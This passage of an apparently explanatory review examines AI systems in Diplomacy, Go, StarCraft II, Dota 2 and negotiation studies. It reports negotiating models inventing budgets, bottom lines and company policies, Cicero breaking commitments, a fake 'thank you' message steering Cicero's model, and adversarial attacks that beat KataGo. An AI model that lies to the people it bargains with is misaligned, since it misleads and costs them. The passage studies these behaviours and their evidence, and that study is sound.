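| People to people | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 45 (2.0%) | 162 (7.1%) |

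By this measure, Cicero broke fewer commitments per message than people did. But each copy of Cicero sent almost twice as many messages as each person, so the totals per game were nearly even, at about 1.3 flags for a copy of Cicero and 1.4 for a person.

The flags are not very reliable. When experts checked 4,792 messages, the software had flagged 39, 20 of them correctly, and missed another 8 it should have flagged. It wrongly flagged about 0.4% of the honest messages. If that rate applied to all players, false alarms would make up about half of the flags on Cicero's messages to people, but about a third of those on people's own messages. Correcting for them would widen the gap in Cicero's favour.

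A more serious limitation is that the software compares messages only with the moves made that same turn, so it would miss a broken alliance or a non-aggression agreement that held for years and then collapsed. It would probably have missed the Russia case, and it might have missed the conditional promise about the North Sea. It also misses people's lies about alliances. Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that Cicero usually made the moves it had just said it would make, but they don't refute Park and colleagues on longer promises.

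#### How people judged each other and Cicero

People judged Cicero's messages to be lies twice as often as other people's messages, but they were poor at detecting lies. They correctly identified five of the 45 lies that other people told them, and marking the same number of messages at random would have caught about three. The 14.4% figure therefore measures how much people distrusted Cicero and is weak evidence of how often it lied. In a survey after the games, 45% of responses agreed that human players communicated transparently, while 17% agreed that the AI players did.

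Wongkamjan and colleagues also conclude that people lied more to Cicero than to each other, and report rates of 3.7% and 0.6%. They divided both counts of lies by the total number of messages people sent, although people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other. Dividing by the messages sent to each kind of recipient gives 5.3% and 2.0%. People still lied to Cicero at a higher rate, but the ratio is less than three rather than about six.

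Human players also commonly changed their plans after making a promise. In a sample from four games, experts identified 16 human messages as deceptive, but the senders had marked 13 of them as truthful. One person playing France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as true and then moved into Burgundy. Unlike Cicero, however, a person may feel bound by a promise or worry about the other player's reaction.

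#### Recognizing the program

Players got better at picking out Cicero as a game went on. Wongkamjan and colleagues measured this with an F-score, which reaches 1 only if a player identifies every copy of Cicero and never mistakes a person for one. The average score rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. They conclude that people can reliably identify the program, but about four of each person's six opponents were copies of Cicero, so someone who labelled every opponent a machine would also have scored about 0.8. The improvement suggests that people learned something during play, but the final score is not strong evidence that they could tell Cicero from a person.

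### How much the talking mattered

In 180 further games, all seven players were copies of Cicero, and three of them could send messages. In some games those three used ordinary language, in others they sent only messages about moves, and in the rest they sent random messages from old human games. The best setting yielded only 0.2 more supply centres than random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia yielded 2.8 more.

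These games show that the content of the copies' messages hardly mattered. They don't show that language was useless, because the comparison was with random messages, not silence. Brown and colleagues had tested a copy of Cicero that sent no messages and ignored the ones it received. It scored 10.5% against six normal copies, while an equal player would get 14.3%.

Talking helped Cicero much more against programs that only imitated human play. It scored 32% against six of them, but 13.7% when it stayed silent. Its score rose to 50% when it sent about four times as many messages, and it did just as well when those messages had no connection to its plans. In human games, players who exchange many friendly messages tend to be allies. The imitation programs had learned this correlation, so they treated talkative opponents as friendly.

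Cicero used the same talkative settings against people in the league. Nobody tested whether people also responded more to the number of messages than to their content.

### Whether people could talk Cicero into bad moves

A false message could mislead Cicero's imitation model in a similar way. In one position, the model gave England a 94% chance of sending an army to Norway. The developers then added a message from Russia thanking England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England had never agreed. The model now gave England an 85% chance of moving to Belgium, as Russia wanted. In human games, people usually send such thanks only after a real agreement, so the model treated the thanks as evidence of one.

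Cicero's planning protected it from this trick by also checking whether a suggested move was good. In another example, Cicero, playing France, offered England a truce. England accepted on condition that France move its armies out of Kiel and Holland, which would have left both exposed. Cicero withdrew its fleet but kept the armies where they were.

The games with people support the same conclusion. Wongkamjan and colleagues had players enter their planned moves before each negotiation, then counted a suggestion as successful if the recipient had not planned the suggested move but adopted it. People's suggestions succeeded 21.1% of the time with other people but only 8.6% of the time with Cicero. Cicero's suggestions to people succeeded 10.9% of the time.

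Wongkamjan and colleagues think people lied to Cicero more because they believed it would not hold a grudge. This belief was roughly correct. Although Cicero read the whole conversation, it did not model relationships over the course of a game. A program that punished broken agreements would give people less reason to lie to it. It is unclear how much people gained by lying, because the study did not track what happened after each lie, and a suggestion that Cicero accepted may have been good for both sides.

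## Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2: people who beat superhuman programs with simple tricks

Unlike people playing against Cicero, Go players exchange no messages, and both see the whole board, so they can mislead an opponent only through their moves. The best Go programs are far stronger than any person, but in games reported in early 2023, an amateur beat one of them 14 times out of 15 using a single trick he had learned from another program.

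Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

### Training an attacker against a frozen copy

KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search then looks ahead, mostly along the moves the network rates highly. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

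*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo. Its way of playing is called an adversarial policy, which is designed to beat one particular system rather than to play well in general.

The attacker began with a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's would have taught it to imitate KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a program in self-play uses its own network to predict its opponent's moves. A random network would lose every game to full-strength KataGo, so the researchers started with an early version of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

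A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked only when KataGo used little or no search. The researchers blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while the result could still change. They then trained a second attacker against the patched program, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training. This attacker found a much more serious weakness.

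### Capturing a loop

The second attacker first places a small group of stones that looks dead, meaning that it cannot avoid capture. KataGo surrounds this group, and its surrounding stones eventually form a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could usually save its stones with a simple move, but it plays elsewhere until the attacker can capture the whole ring and win the game.

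In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before the tenth move. The attacker set up the inner group from move 20 and began the encirclement at move 74. KataGo could still have saved the ring until move 189, and the researchers think that a player with only a few months' experience might have found the right move. In most of the attacker's wins, KataGo's estimate stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed one move before the capture.

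| KataGo's search | Attacker's win rate | Games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good home hardware, so more search is not a practical defence. The last two rows are based on only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance, but other tests by Wang and colleagues confirm that search helps somewhat.

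Search doesn't fix the problem because the network guides it. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search spends little effort on moves that would save it. The attacker also learned to set its trap further ahead. In a sample of its wins, the last chance to save the ring came about six moves before the capture against KataGo with less search, and about eight moves before against KataGo with 10 million visits. The researchers also took five lost positions from games at 1 million visits and gave KataGo a billion visits to find a winning move, but it chose a losing move in all five.

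#### Why the network misjudges the ring

Wang and colleagues changed one or two stones in several positions to break the ring without changing which groups were safe, which were doomed, or which moves were best. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the original and altered positions very differently, so the network was reacting to the ring itself.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that the network uses a local method to evaluate whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on larger groups. The method could still work in almost every normal game, because large rings are rare. This explanation fits the evidence, but nobody has traced the full calculation inside the network. Wang and colleagues found a few parts of a late layer that responded strongly to whether a ring was complete.

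#### The attacker is a poor player

Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a Go novice, beat the attacker by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The team also put it on a public Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games and was ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. These games were slightly unfair to the attacker because it predicted its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo. But an accurate model of each person would probably not have helped much, since the attacker did badly even against some other versions of KataGo.

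The attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but the attacker loses to novices. A single scale of playing strength can't represent all three results, so the researchers had not simply built a better Go program.

### Kellin Pelrine's games

Kellin Pelrine, another of the researchers, studied records of the attacker's games and learned to use the trick without computer help during play. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. It was the strongest program then available on the KGS server. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another strong program, when each used 100,000 visits.

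He then gave JBXKata005 a head start of three, five and finally nine stones, and won each time. According to Wang and colleagues, a professional with a nine-stone head start would almost never lose to any opponent, human or machine.

Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* (2023) places Pelrine one level below the top amateur ranking. Setting up the ring while holding enough of the rest of the board takes skill, so a beginner might not be able to do the same. But his results show that a person can understand the weakness and exploit it repeatedly, which would be much harder if the attack depended on one exact sequence of moves.

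People have also used the trick to beat other Go programs, including ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Sai and Golaxy, according to *Vision transformer*, a page on the researchers' website. The trained attacker won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had practised against. Pelrine did better because he could adapt the trick to a new opponent, while the attacker kept predicting the moves KataGo would have made.

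### Three attempts at a defence

A novice can learn to avoid the trap from a short explanation, but KataGo remained vulnerable even after training against it. From December 2022, Wu started a small share of KataGo's self-play games, initially 0.08%, from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the improved networks, it won 47% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

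*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested this defence on later networks and also tested two other defences. In the second defence, a program and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The program played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. If the local design had caused the weakness, this change should have removed it.

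| Defence | New attack | Visits by the defending program | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 network | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Same network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same network | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Training on more attack positions, May 2024 network | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
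| Same program | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Same program | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences failed against new attacks, though two of them made the attacks harder. The program trained over nine rounds beat every earlier attacker it had trained against. A separately trained attacker needed less than 5% of that program's computing to beat it at 512 visits, but almost never won at 4,096. The final attacker still won often at high visit counts, but needed 26% of the defender's computing.

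Comparing the May 2024 and December 2023 networks at 65,536 visits is misleading because they faced different attackers. The May network did worse, but the attacker that beat it may simply have been better.

The transformer result is the most informative of the three. The transformer reached roughly the level of top professionals with 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. It was still vulnerable to the ring attack, and even the original attacker, which had never played it, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. The convolutional design therefore can't be the whole cause, although a much larger transformer might behave differently. Tseng and colleagues also cite a hybrid of the two designs that another team found to be more robust but still vulnerable.

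Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one. Some used a longer ring or a smaller group inside it, but these differences matter little to a person. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, KataGo's developer confirmed that the attacks on the transformer and the nine-round program still relied on rings.

The "gift" attack exploited a different mistake. KataGo gave up two stones in a situation where it then needed to capture one back, but Go's rule against repeating an earlier board position blocked the recapture. KataGo made this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids. Training against rings could not have been expected to cover this mistake, which suggests that other blind spots remain.

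### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The defences may protect KataGo better against people than against trained attackers. Pelrine beat the December 2023 network by hand in a game published on *Adversarial policies in Go*, but the program used only one visit per move. According to the site, the technique takes more precision as search increases and is hard for people to learn. Tseng and colleagues report that an expert could also carry out some of the ring attacks on the defended programs.

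The newest network that they attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't show whether the current KataGo has the same weakness. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still treats the original attack as a standard example. It also describes MADRID, a faster method that searches for situations a program handles badly and doesn't require training an attacker. Searches that need less computing would help defenders too, because finding the attacks in the nine-round defence took 18 times as much computing as training the defender.

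KataGo is still much stronger than people in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one after receiving a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. He chose the handicap because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", as Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* (2026). He won the deciding game by playing for territory and avoiding fights, so the match doesn't show whether the ring attack still works.

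Shin did notice another weakness. He told The Korea Times, in *Humans strike back* (2026), that KataGo "doesn't take desperate risks" even when it is behind. A losing human player may try an unsound move, hoping the opponent will answer it badly. KataGo learned by playing copies of itself, which would usually find the right answer, so its training would rarely have rewarded such moves. Shin could therefore protect his lead without facing many traps.

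### AlphaStar and the repeated raid

A professional exploited a different kind of mistake in StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and see only the parts of the map near their forces. In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. Komincz then beat AlphaStar in a live game that DeepMind staged when it presented those matches in January 2019.

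Komincz flew a transport to the edge of AlphaStar's base and dropped a couple of strong ground units there. AlphaStar turned its whole army around to deal with them, so Komincz picked up the units and flew away. When the army set out again, he came back. A few defenders left at home would have stopped the raid, but AlphaStar's army kept going back and forth while Komincz built a force large enough to beat it.

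This was one game against a new version of the program. The versions that won in December could view all the visible parts of the map at once, but the live version had to move a camera as people do, and DeepMind had trained it for only seven days. The stronger versions may not have made the same mistake.

DeepMind later trained AlphaStar in a league that included "exploiters", programs trained to find and attack weaknesses in the main ones. This resembles the method used against KataGo, except that the main programs kept learning from their defeats. In October 2019 DeepMind reported that the final version ranked above 99.8% of active players. Its opponents had agreed that they might face AlphaStar but didn't know which games it was in, so they had little chance to study it or try the same trick twice. The same was true of DeepNash's opponents on Gravon.

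#### Did AlphaStar feint?

Komincz's raid worked much like a feint, the tactic that Park and colleagues say AlphaStar learned. They say its game data demonstrate this, but they cite a 2019 Vox news article by Kelsey Piper about the January presentation rather than an analysis of game records.

That is weak evidence that AlphaStar learned to mislead its opponents. A single game may not show whether an army that advances, draws a response and then attacks elsewhere was feinting or abandoned one attack when a better one appeared. AlphaStar also began by imitating human games, in which players feint, so it could have copied the movement without learning why it works.

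A feint only works if the opponent sees it, so a better test would check whether AlphaStar sent troops on such detours much more often when the opponent could see them, and whether it then attacked the place the defenders had left. If it did both, the case would be fairly strong. Even then, the tactic would be ordinary play, since StarCraft players expect feints.

### OpenAI Five and the public

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy the other's base. Each player controls one character, and computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march along set paths towards the enemy. OpenAI first built a bot for one-on-one games, which beat the professional Danil "Dendi" Ishutin in August 2017. Members of the public then played it and soon found ways to win. One player got the bot's creeps to chase him around the map instead of fighting. Several dozen creeps followed him while his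 own creeps wore down the bot's undefended tower.

The five-player program, OpenAI Five, beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none in April 2019. A few days later, OpenAI let anyone play against it online. Over four days it played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%.

Only 29 teams accounted for the 42 losses, and one of them reportedly won ten games in a row. A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, so this team had almost certainly found a method that worked far more than half the time. OpenAI Five did not learn during the event, so a method that worked once would keep working.

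The 99.4% figure accurately measures how OpenAI Five did against the teams that played it, but it is a poor guide to how the program would do against the next team that learns the winning method.

### What self-play leaves out

KataGo and OpenAI Five trained mainly by playing against themselves, and AlphaStar did so in part. Such training does little to correct mistakes in situations that never arise when a program plays copies of itself.

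Suppose a position comes up in a fraction f of self-play games, and misjudging it lowers the program's chance of winning by d. Across all games, the mistake lowers the program's average chance of winning by f × d. If the position occurs once in 10,000 games and d is 0.9, the drop is 0.009 percentage points, which is far too small to show up in the program's results. If an opponent can create the position in nine games out of ten, the drop is 81 percentage points, even though the program plays the same way as before.

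The blind spot does even less harm in self-play, because both copies share it. A copy of KataGo that considers a ring safe is unlikely to attack one. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that playing only against an identical opponent discourages exploration and leaves the program stuck with a flawed way of judging groups. Their evidence is indirect. They showed that the weakness persists when the network is changed, but they did not train a Go program by another method to see whether it would be immune.

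The rarity of these positions can't fully explain the losses either. The nine-round program met ring attacks in a large share of its training games and still lost to slightly different ones. It had learned to stop particular attacks, but not that a ring can be captured like any other group. Libratus could repair its play overnight one bet size at a time, but a Go program has no similar list of shapes to work through.

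KataGo had been in public use for about three years before Wang and colleagues published their attack, and enthusiasts and professionals had studied its play closely. As far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the ring before. Opponents who try to win by playing good Go seldom build the strange positions the attack needs, so even a long record of wins against them is weak evidence that a program has no such weakness.

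## Language-model negotiators facing people and acting for them

Unlike Go players, bargainers often don't know when they have lost. Someone who sells a flat for less than the buyer would have paid may never learn the buyer's limit, so they can't tell whether they lost money or why. The buyer may have deceived them, for instance by inventing a cheaper flat elsewhere, or may have worked out more accurately what each term of the deal was worth. If AI agents did the bargaining, the buyer's agent may have been better. Experiments with language-model agents, which are large language models that take actions such as making offers, now provide some evidence about all three kinds of loss.

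### GPT-5 against business students

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had students bargain with OpenAI's GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course at an elite American business school. The students knew they were facing an AI, and each negotiation lasted at most six rounds of messages.

In one case, students sold a small property to GPT-5 and bargained only over the price. The surplus to divide was 200,000, the gap between the two sides' reservation prices. In the other case, a recruiter and a job candidate had to settle seven issues, including salary, start date, location and holidays. Each side scored points for the terms it wanted, and some terms mattered much more to one side than to the other.

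GPT-5 sometimes worked with extra scaffolding that had it write private notes before each message on the offers so far and the other side's likely priorities, then plan what to say next.

| Case | Students' role | Deals analysed | Students' share of the surplus | GPT-5's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Property, GPT-5 without scaffolding | Seller | 34 | 42% | 58% |
| Property, GPT-5 with scaffolding | Seller | 34 | 38% | 62% |
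| Job offer, GPT-5 with scaffolding | Recruiter or candidate | 40 | 54% | 46% |

GPT-5's lead in the property case is statistically significant with and without scaffolding. The students' lead in the job case is not.

Zhu and colleagues call their results evidence of "AGI-level performance", which is too strong. Students always sold the property, and no two students played this case against each other, so the figures can't separate GPT-5's skill from any advantage of being the buyer. Roles can matter a lot. In the job case, students averaged about 33,700 points as recruiters and 23,100 as candidates. That gap is larger than the one between students and GPT-5, although with only 20 students in each role, it could be due to chance.

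The students were also trained but not experienced. In the 89 property sessions, only four students reported negotiating frequently or professionally, though 25 didn't answer the question.

The job case is weak evidence that GPT-5 matched the students. With 40 deals, the 95% interval for the students' share runs from 44.5% to 62.9%, so they may have done clearly better than GPT-5 or slightly worse. They had just received coaching in this type of negotiation, and they did the exercise in their own time, when some may have had help.

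### Was GPT-5 better at the arithmetic?

Calculation helps in a negotiation over several issues. If a candidate cares little about the start date and the recruiter cares a lot, the candidate should let the recruiter choose the date in return for more pay. A negotiator who overlooks such a trade loses money even if everyone is honest.

Zhu and colleagues measured this skill with another job case, in which students bargained with students and each model bargained with a copy of itself. The 23 pairs of students created 87.4% of the largest possible surplus, missing about $9,000 out of $71,500. Pairs of GPT-5 agents created 96.0% without scaffolding, but pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents created 80.0%, significantly less than the students.

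So GPT-5 seems to find good trades more reliably than students do, but this doesn't explain its results against them. It did best in the property case, where there were no trades to find, and no better than the students in the job case, where there were many. Its advantage in bargaining over the price must have come from something else, such as lies, bolder opening offers, slower concessions or more persuasive arguments.

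### How much the lies were worth

Zhu and colleagues studied lying by having 13 models bargain with each other. Another language model, given both sides' private instructions, judged the transcripts. It counted a lie when an agent invented a fact to gain leverage or misstated its own limits or the rules of the case.

In some examples, the models clearly made false claims. In a negotiation over clearing storm debris, OpenAI's o4-mini, playing a homeowner with a budget of $17,000, offered about $9,500 and said "That's truly my max." Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing the contractor, called $8,875 its absolute bottom line when it could have accepted $7,000. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, playing a recruiter, claimed that company lawyers had prohibited a temporary posting that the candidate wanted, although the instructions allowed it.

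Other examples are closer to ordinary hard bargaining. When the same recruiter called a location "non-negotiable", the judge counted the statement as a lie because the case allowed two other cities. Many human recruiters would say this about a strong preference. The lie counts include some firm positions as well as false claims of fact.

A separate judge, which saw only the transcript, rated each agent from 0 to 100 as a partner for repeat business. The scores combined integrity, reliability, reciprocity, collaboration and conduct.

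| Model, without scaffolding | Average share of the surplus | Lies per 100 messages | Reputation score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 23 | 64.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 40 | 63.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54% | 27 | 63.2 |
| Grok 4 | 52% | 11 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 34 | 64.4 |
| Grok 3 mini | 45% | 6 | 56.4 |

GPT-5.2 had the highest reputation score of all 13 models and the second-highest rate of lying. A pleasant, organized negotiator can apparently lie in a third of its messages and still seem like a good business partner. The reputation judge couldn't check claims about budgets or company policy, which put it in much the same position as a person reading the other side's messages.

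Lying was associated with slightly better deals. In the cases with several issues, an agent that told one more lie per message than its opponent, a very large difference in honesty, got 3.2 percentage points more of the surplus. An agent that told one more lie in every three messages would get only about one point more. The analysis can't show that the lies caused the better deals.

The reputation figures are even harder to interpret. An agent whose reputation score was ten points lower than its opponent's got about 2.3 percentage points more of the surplus. Tough bargaining may win more and also annoy the other side. But the judge had instructions to mark down one-sided demands, so some agents may have received low scores because they won more.

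GPT-5's own results also suggest that it didn't depend on lies. In the debris case, scaffolding cut its lies from 29 to 13 per 100 messages, while its share of the surplus fell only from 63% to 60%, a difference that could be due to chance. The grocery experiments showed that training for profit can make a bargaining model less honest, but a strong model might lose little by telling the truth.

All these figures come from models bargaining with models. They don't show how often GPT-5 lied to the students or whether the students believed it. People might be easier to fool than another model, especially about prices. Many models lied more when price was the only issue. For example, o4-mini went from 6 to 47 lies per 100 messages. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because most arguments about a price rest on claims the other side can't check, such as costs or rival quotes.

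### A trading game for people, language models and Bayesian agents

Calculation is easier to study on its own in a game without conversation. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google DeepMind, groups of three traded coloured chips. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player had their own value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour. Players took turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, and each made three offers. They could see each other's chips but not each other's values.

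The researchers recruited 216 people online and paid them their gains from one of two games. They then repeated the games with groups of language models (GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro) and groups of Bayesian agents. Bayesian agents are programs that calculate probabilities for the other players' values and update them after every trade or refusal.

Suppose a Bayesian agent values blue chips at 90 cents each and offers nine green chips, worth $4.50, for ten blue ones, worth $9 to it. Another player would profit from the trade if they valued blue chips at less than 45 cents each. Each of the other two players has a 39% chance of valuing them that low, so there is a 63% chance that at least one does. The agent's expected gain is therefore about $2.82, the most that any opening offer of green for blue can bring.

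The Bayesian agents achieved 74% to 80% of the largest total gain possible without leaving anyone worse off. In the games with three colours, people achieved 59% and GPT-4o 62%. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. People and GPT-4o reached similar totals through different behaviour. People's offers tended to follow norms of fairness, and other people often refused them. GPT-4o made generous offers that other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted.

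These results are weak evidence of who would exploit whom, because the researchers never mixed the groups. When three identical agents trade, their total gain measures how well they find useful trades, not how much they can take from someone else. GPT-4o's generosity didn't reduce the total because the chips went to another copy of GPT-4o. People or Bayesian agents might have exploited the same generosity. Both language models date from May 2024, so newer ones may play differently.

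The Bayesian agents might not do as well against people either. They assume that others will accept any trade that benefits them. In the example, a person who values blue at 44 cents would gain only 10 cents from a trade that earns the agent $4.50, and might refuse because it seems unfair. The agent would then conclude that blue chips are worth at least 45 cents to this person and permanently rule out the true value. Someone who knew this could refuse early offers to push up the price, much as a player in matching pennies can fake a habit to mislead a program that is recording it.

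### How people treat an opponent they know is an AI

For *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 participants at the University of Osaka bargain over how to divide 100 points in each of ten rounds in March 2026. A third bargained with other people and the rest with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and everyone knew whether their opponent was a person or the model.

The first player proposes a split. If the second player refuses, they make a counter-offer. If the first player refuses that, they make a final offer. Each delay multiplies the first player's points by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4. If the players refuse every offer, both get nothing.

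Game theory gives a clear prediction for two players who care only about points, which comes from working backwards:

1. In the last stage, the second player would accept almost nothing, so the first player can take all 100 points. After two delays, these are worth 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.
2. In the middle stage, the second player must therefore offer 60 points, which are worth 60 × 0.6 = 36 to the first player. The second player keeps 40, worth 40 × 0.4 = 16.
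3. At the start, the first player needs to offer only 16.

Almost nobody offered that little. Half the participants who faced GPT-5.4 also played under a rule that linked its earnings to people's pay. Under this rule, a participant's pay had a 50% chance of depending on the points an AI agent earned in another participant's game.

| Measure | Against a person | Against GPT-5.4 | Against GPT-5.4, earnings linked to people |
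| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average opening offer by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Average points for people who moved first | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| Average points for people who moved second | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |

People offered GPT-5.4 about 3.5 points less than they offered each other, and those who moved first earned about five points more against it. Negotiations failed, leaving players with nothing, in 1.9% of rounds against GPT-5.4 under the ordinary rule, compared with 8.5% of rounds between people.

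GPT-5.4 showed little sign of exploiting anyone. It opened with an offer of 40 in 253 of 260 rounds. When it refused a person's opening offer, it usually replied by offering them more than half the points. In 40 of 41 such cases, it would have earned more by accepting the first offer. GPT-5.4 is newer than the model that outbargained the business students, but it had only basic instructions and could exchange only offers, not arguments. A language model's bargaining strength seems to depend heavily on the setting.

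The most useful result for a company is that acceptance rose from 86.0% to 97.6% when the AI's earnings could go to a person. Refusing a poor offer may cost that person money, whereas it punishes nobody if the machine represents no one. Real bargaining agents nearly always represent someone, so a seller's agent might get better prices by reminding customers of the shopkeeper behind it. A seller could also profit by lying about a shopkeeper who doesn't exist.

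The evidence for this effect is weaker than it looks. The main statistical test treats every offer as independent, although each of the 26 people in each group responded to several. Participants also had to infer that the AI's points could benefit someone else, because Fu and colleagues told them only that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings. Many later said this rule had not strongly affected their decisions.

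The experiment also bears on whether a system should disclose that it is an AI. Cicero's developers worried that people would treat a known machine differently, and in Osaka they did. But the machine lost only a few points in a hundred as a result, at least in a game where opponents couldn't join forces against it.

### Agents that bargain for people

People may soon do less of this bargaining themselves. *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let AI agents trade its employees' belongings. In December 2025, 69 volunteers from its San Francisco office each received $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them, usually for less than ten minutes, about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. The agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack, an office messaging service, without consulting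 the volunteers again.

The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants didn't know that the models differed, or which version would determine what they exchanged. The exchanges followed one of the Opus-only versions, in which agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

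Running the same market several times let Anthropic compare what happened to the same person, or the same item, with a different model.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of having Opus rather than Haiku | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
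| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The average item sold for about $20 and the median item for $12, so these price differences are substantial. People in the real market averaged 5.4 deals each, so a difference of about $2.50 per deal comes to roughly $14 per person, not counting the deals that Haiku failed to make.

Individual items show how the gap arose. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, attracted several bidders and sold it for $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $30 less than Opus did, after a buyer talked it down to $35. This difference seems to have come from the opening price and the competition among buyers, with no sign of deception. In another case, one seller sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with an Opus agent and $38 with a Haiku agent.

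The price estimates cover only completed deals, and the agents chose which deals to pursue. If Opus was better at finding good opportunities, the estimates may overstate its skill at haggling, although its owner would benefit from either skill.

#### Did people notice?

After the trading, participants saw their results from all four markets and rated them without knowing which model had represented them. On a fairness scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

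Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. This is plausible, but the survey is too small to establish it. With 28 people, a split of 17 to 11 is compatible with about 41% to 78% of people preferring Opus. The fairness averages could also hide complaints. If one end of the scale stood for the buyer and the other for the seller, the ratings of a Haiku user who sold too cheaply and another who paid too much would have cancelled each other out.

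People were also judging more than prices, because they ranked whole bundles of things bought and sold. Someone might prefer a bundle with a book they wanted even if the agent overpaid by $3. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, and a lower price would not have made that a good purchase.

A disadvantage like this would be harder to notice in an ordinary market. These participants could compare four sets of results for their own belongings, while most sellers see only one. Someone whose agent sold a bike for $38 couldn't know that another agent might have got $65.

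The trial was small, and its 69 participants were volunteers from the company that makes the models, trading with colleagues. Only 52 of them finished the survey. Nobody exchanged goods on the terms that Haiku had agreed, so nobody lost money by being represented by it. Agents working for competing businesses would have stronger reasons to take advantage of a weaker agent.

### Can better instructions make up for a weaker agent?

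Some participants told their agents to be friendly, while others asked for hard bargaining and low opening bids. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or on the price buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices in their interviews. Anthropic notes that this result is in some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that how people instruct their agents affects the results.

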